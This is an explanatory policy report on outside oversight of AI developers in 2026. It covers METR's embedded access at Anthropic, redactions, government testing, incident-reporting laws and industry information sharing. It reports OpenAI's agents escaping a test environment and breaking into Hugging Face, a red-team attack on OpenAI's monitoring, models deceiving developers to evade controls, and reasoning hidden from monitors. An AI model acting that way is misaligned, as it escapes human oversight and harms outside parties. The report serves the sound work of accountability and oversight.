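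For its November work, METR could disclose any redaction by Anthropic and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show others how to go faster.

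The argument for redaction is stronger here than for most secrets, because the study was about how to speed up AI research. Redaction also protects Anthropic's lead. But researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, and the redactions kept it from other experts who might have helped to settle what it meant.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A reviewer who receives a finished report depends on the company to decide what goes into it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access like an employee's, and can follow decisions as staff make them. METR had already moved toward embedded evaluation with a pilot in early 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access and more editorial independence than it had before.

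In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic conceded in the announcement that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

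Within about a month, a METR team had started to receive its access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic is setting up three tiers.

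| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can demand redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. This chapter is the closest to the purpose of ASL-3, so the public's best outside check on those safeguards currently can't be published without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

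The right to challenge redactions is valuable because a company that hides something embarrassing risks a public complaint. METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Architecture can matter for safety. For example, a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would leave monitors with less to read.

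Six evaluators also cannot check a large developer by reading its transcripts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its incidents. If each evaluator read 100 a day for 250 days, the team would read 150,000 in a year, or about one in 3,200. They will have to rely on software, samples and employees who tell them where to look.

Employees will speak openly with outside evaluators only if they feel safe. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was finalising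 contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the case shows why METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff. A contract could also specify what an employee may tell an evaluator without asking first.

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The main reason for doubt is that Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement. Accenture would also put a large investment at risk by publishing a damaging report, and it earns part of its income by helping businesses adopt AI. METR is less exposed financially, with funding commitments of around $71 million over six months recorded in its *Updates*. Its staff have also kept finding problems in systems they were invited to test. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research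 had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

Evaluators who hold a developer's secrets become targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. Anthropic issued its own computers to the METR team, which probably reduces this risk but also lets the company monitor what the evaluators do.

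### Government testers

Anthropic made its commitments to the US government on 30 June 2026, the day officials lifted the export controls on Claude Fable 5. It promised to give officials expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before broad release. It also promised to assign technical staff to help and to provide computing power.

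Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. Officials will see its threat intelligence reports before publication. The company will also take part in a clearing house for software vulnerabilities created by a presidential order of 2 June.

These promises address part of what went wrong that month, when Amazon told officials about a jailbreak and they had no agreed way to judge it. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant and set no deadline for notifying anyone. Its staff considered Amazon's finding minor, so this rule might not have required them to report it.

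Governments also need to share information with developers. In a statement during the suspension, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. A developer can't reproduce an attack or fix the weakness behind it from a verbal description. The June commitments bind only Anthropic, so officials could again refuse to provide more than that.

Government testing also does little for the public unless the testers publish their findings themselves.

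### What the law requires

Companies can drop voluntary arrangements when they lose interest, but laws in Europe and the United States now impose some of the same duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply, and companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they meet the Act. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies directly.

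| | EU code of practice, under the AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 |
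| Deadline for a first incident report | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Review of the safety framework | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| Outside evaluation | Usually required, with exceptions | Not required, but larger developers must disclose how far outsiders took part |

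New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's approach, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. In California, the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would not qualify on either ground. It might qualify under another provision, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could still be disputing this after the 15-day reporting deadline. The EU code is broader on this point because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

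California's deadline also starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never searches its records has nothing to report. The law would work better if it required developers to keep and examine the relevant records.

SB 53 requires larger developers to follow the safety framework they publish, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and far less for the leading developers. Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who calls the compliance document weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. If he is right, Anthropic could break a promise in its Responsible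 Scaling Policy without breaking the law.

California also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to act. The law does not give the same protection to staff who talk to a private evaluator, the kind of contact at issue in the OpenAI dismissals.

The state rules may not last, because Anthropic has given Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. Zvi thinks the draft is stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it would be clearly better than passing nothing. One federal rule would be simpler than several state ones, but states could no longer tighten their rules after an incident, when legislators are most likely to act.

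### Sharing between companies

Suppose the same jailbreak works on the products of four developers, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing it within a month. If they share their findings, all four can repair it as soon as one notices. Otherwise, each developer has to find the jailbreak itself first.

chance that at least one notices = 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 per cent

The real gain would be smaller, because developers tend to watch the same forums and miss the same things. Some jailbreaks also work on only one company's filters. Still, even imperfect sharing could help more than a large increase in any one company's monitoring.

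AI companies share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models and safeguards, threats such as unauthorised access, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement lets members exchange details that would help attackers if they became public, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well it works. The Forum could publish how many warnings its members exchanged in a year and how many led to a repair, without describing any attack.

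OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face breach prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's own incidents, so disclosure by one company has already helped another find problems. Other developers only had to learn that models could escape from a test environment and attack outsiders, and OpenAI did not need to reveal a working exploit to tell them that.

The need for secrecy is therefore a good reason to withhold the wording of a jailbreak, but a poor reason to withhold the fact that a safeguard failed, roughly how it failed and how long the repair took. Competition is a harder obstacle to sharing. A developer that learns to block an attack while annoying fewer customers has an advantage over its rivals, and details of an incident during training can reveal how a developer trains its models. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in November.

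Fear of the consequences may be the largest obstacle to sharing. Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to a shutdown of nearly three weeks, so any developer has reason to worry about what a competitor or government might do with an admission of weakness. Lawyers could also use a shared incident report as evidence that a company knew about a danger. Aviation regulators partly solved a similar problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Lawmakers could similarly protect prompt, honest reports between AI developers, while leaving companies liable for the harm itself. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale should also help, since a finding that both sides rate as low severity is less likely to cause panic.

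### What outsiders still cannot verify

People who have access now, or might soon get it, could check some important claims about safeguards, but the public still has only the company's account.

| Claim | What a checker would need | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly known universal jailbreaks have stayed within Anthropic's 2025 forecast | The date each jailbreak appeared and the date its repair went live | Anthropic's verdict |
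| Nobody reached the model weights during the contractors' misuse of a login key | Access logs for the period, and proof that the logs are complete | Anthropic's statement |
| OpenAI's monitoring now catches escapes quickly | A sample of training runs that OpenAI did not choose | OpenAI's account of individual cases |

None of these checks would require a company to publish a secret. An embedded evaluator could compare the dates, confirm or correct the number of days a jailbreak was available, and publish only that number. METR's terms at Anthropic appear to allow this. For the weights, the evaluator would also have to test whether a staged theft appears in the logs, because even a full set of logs contains only what the company's systems recorded.
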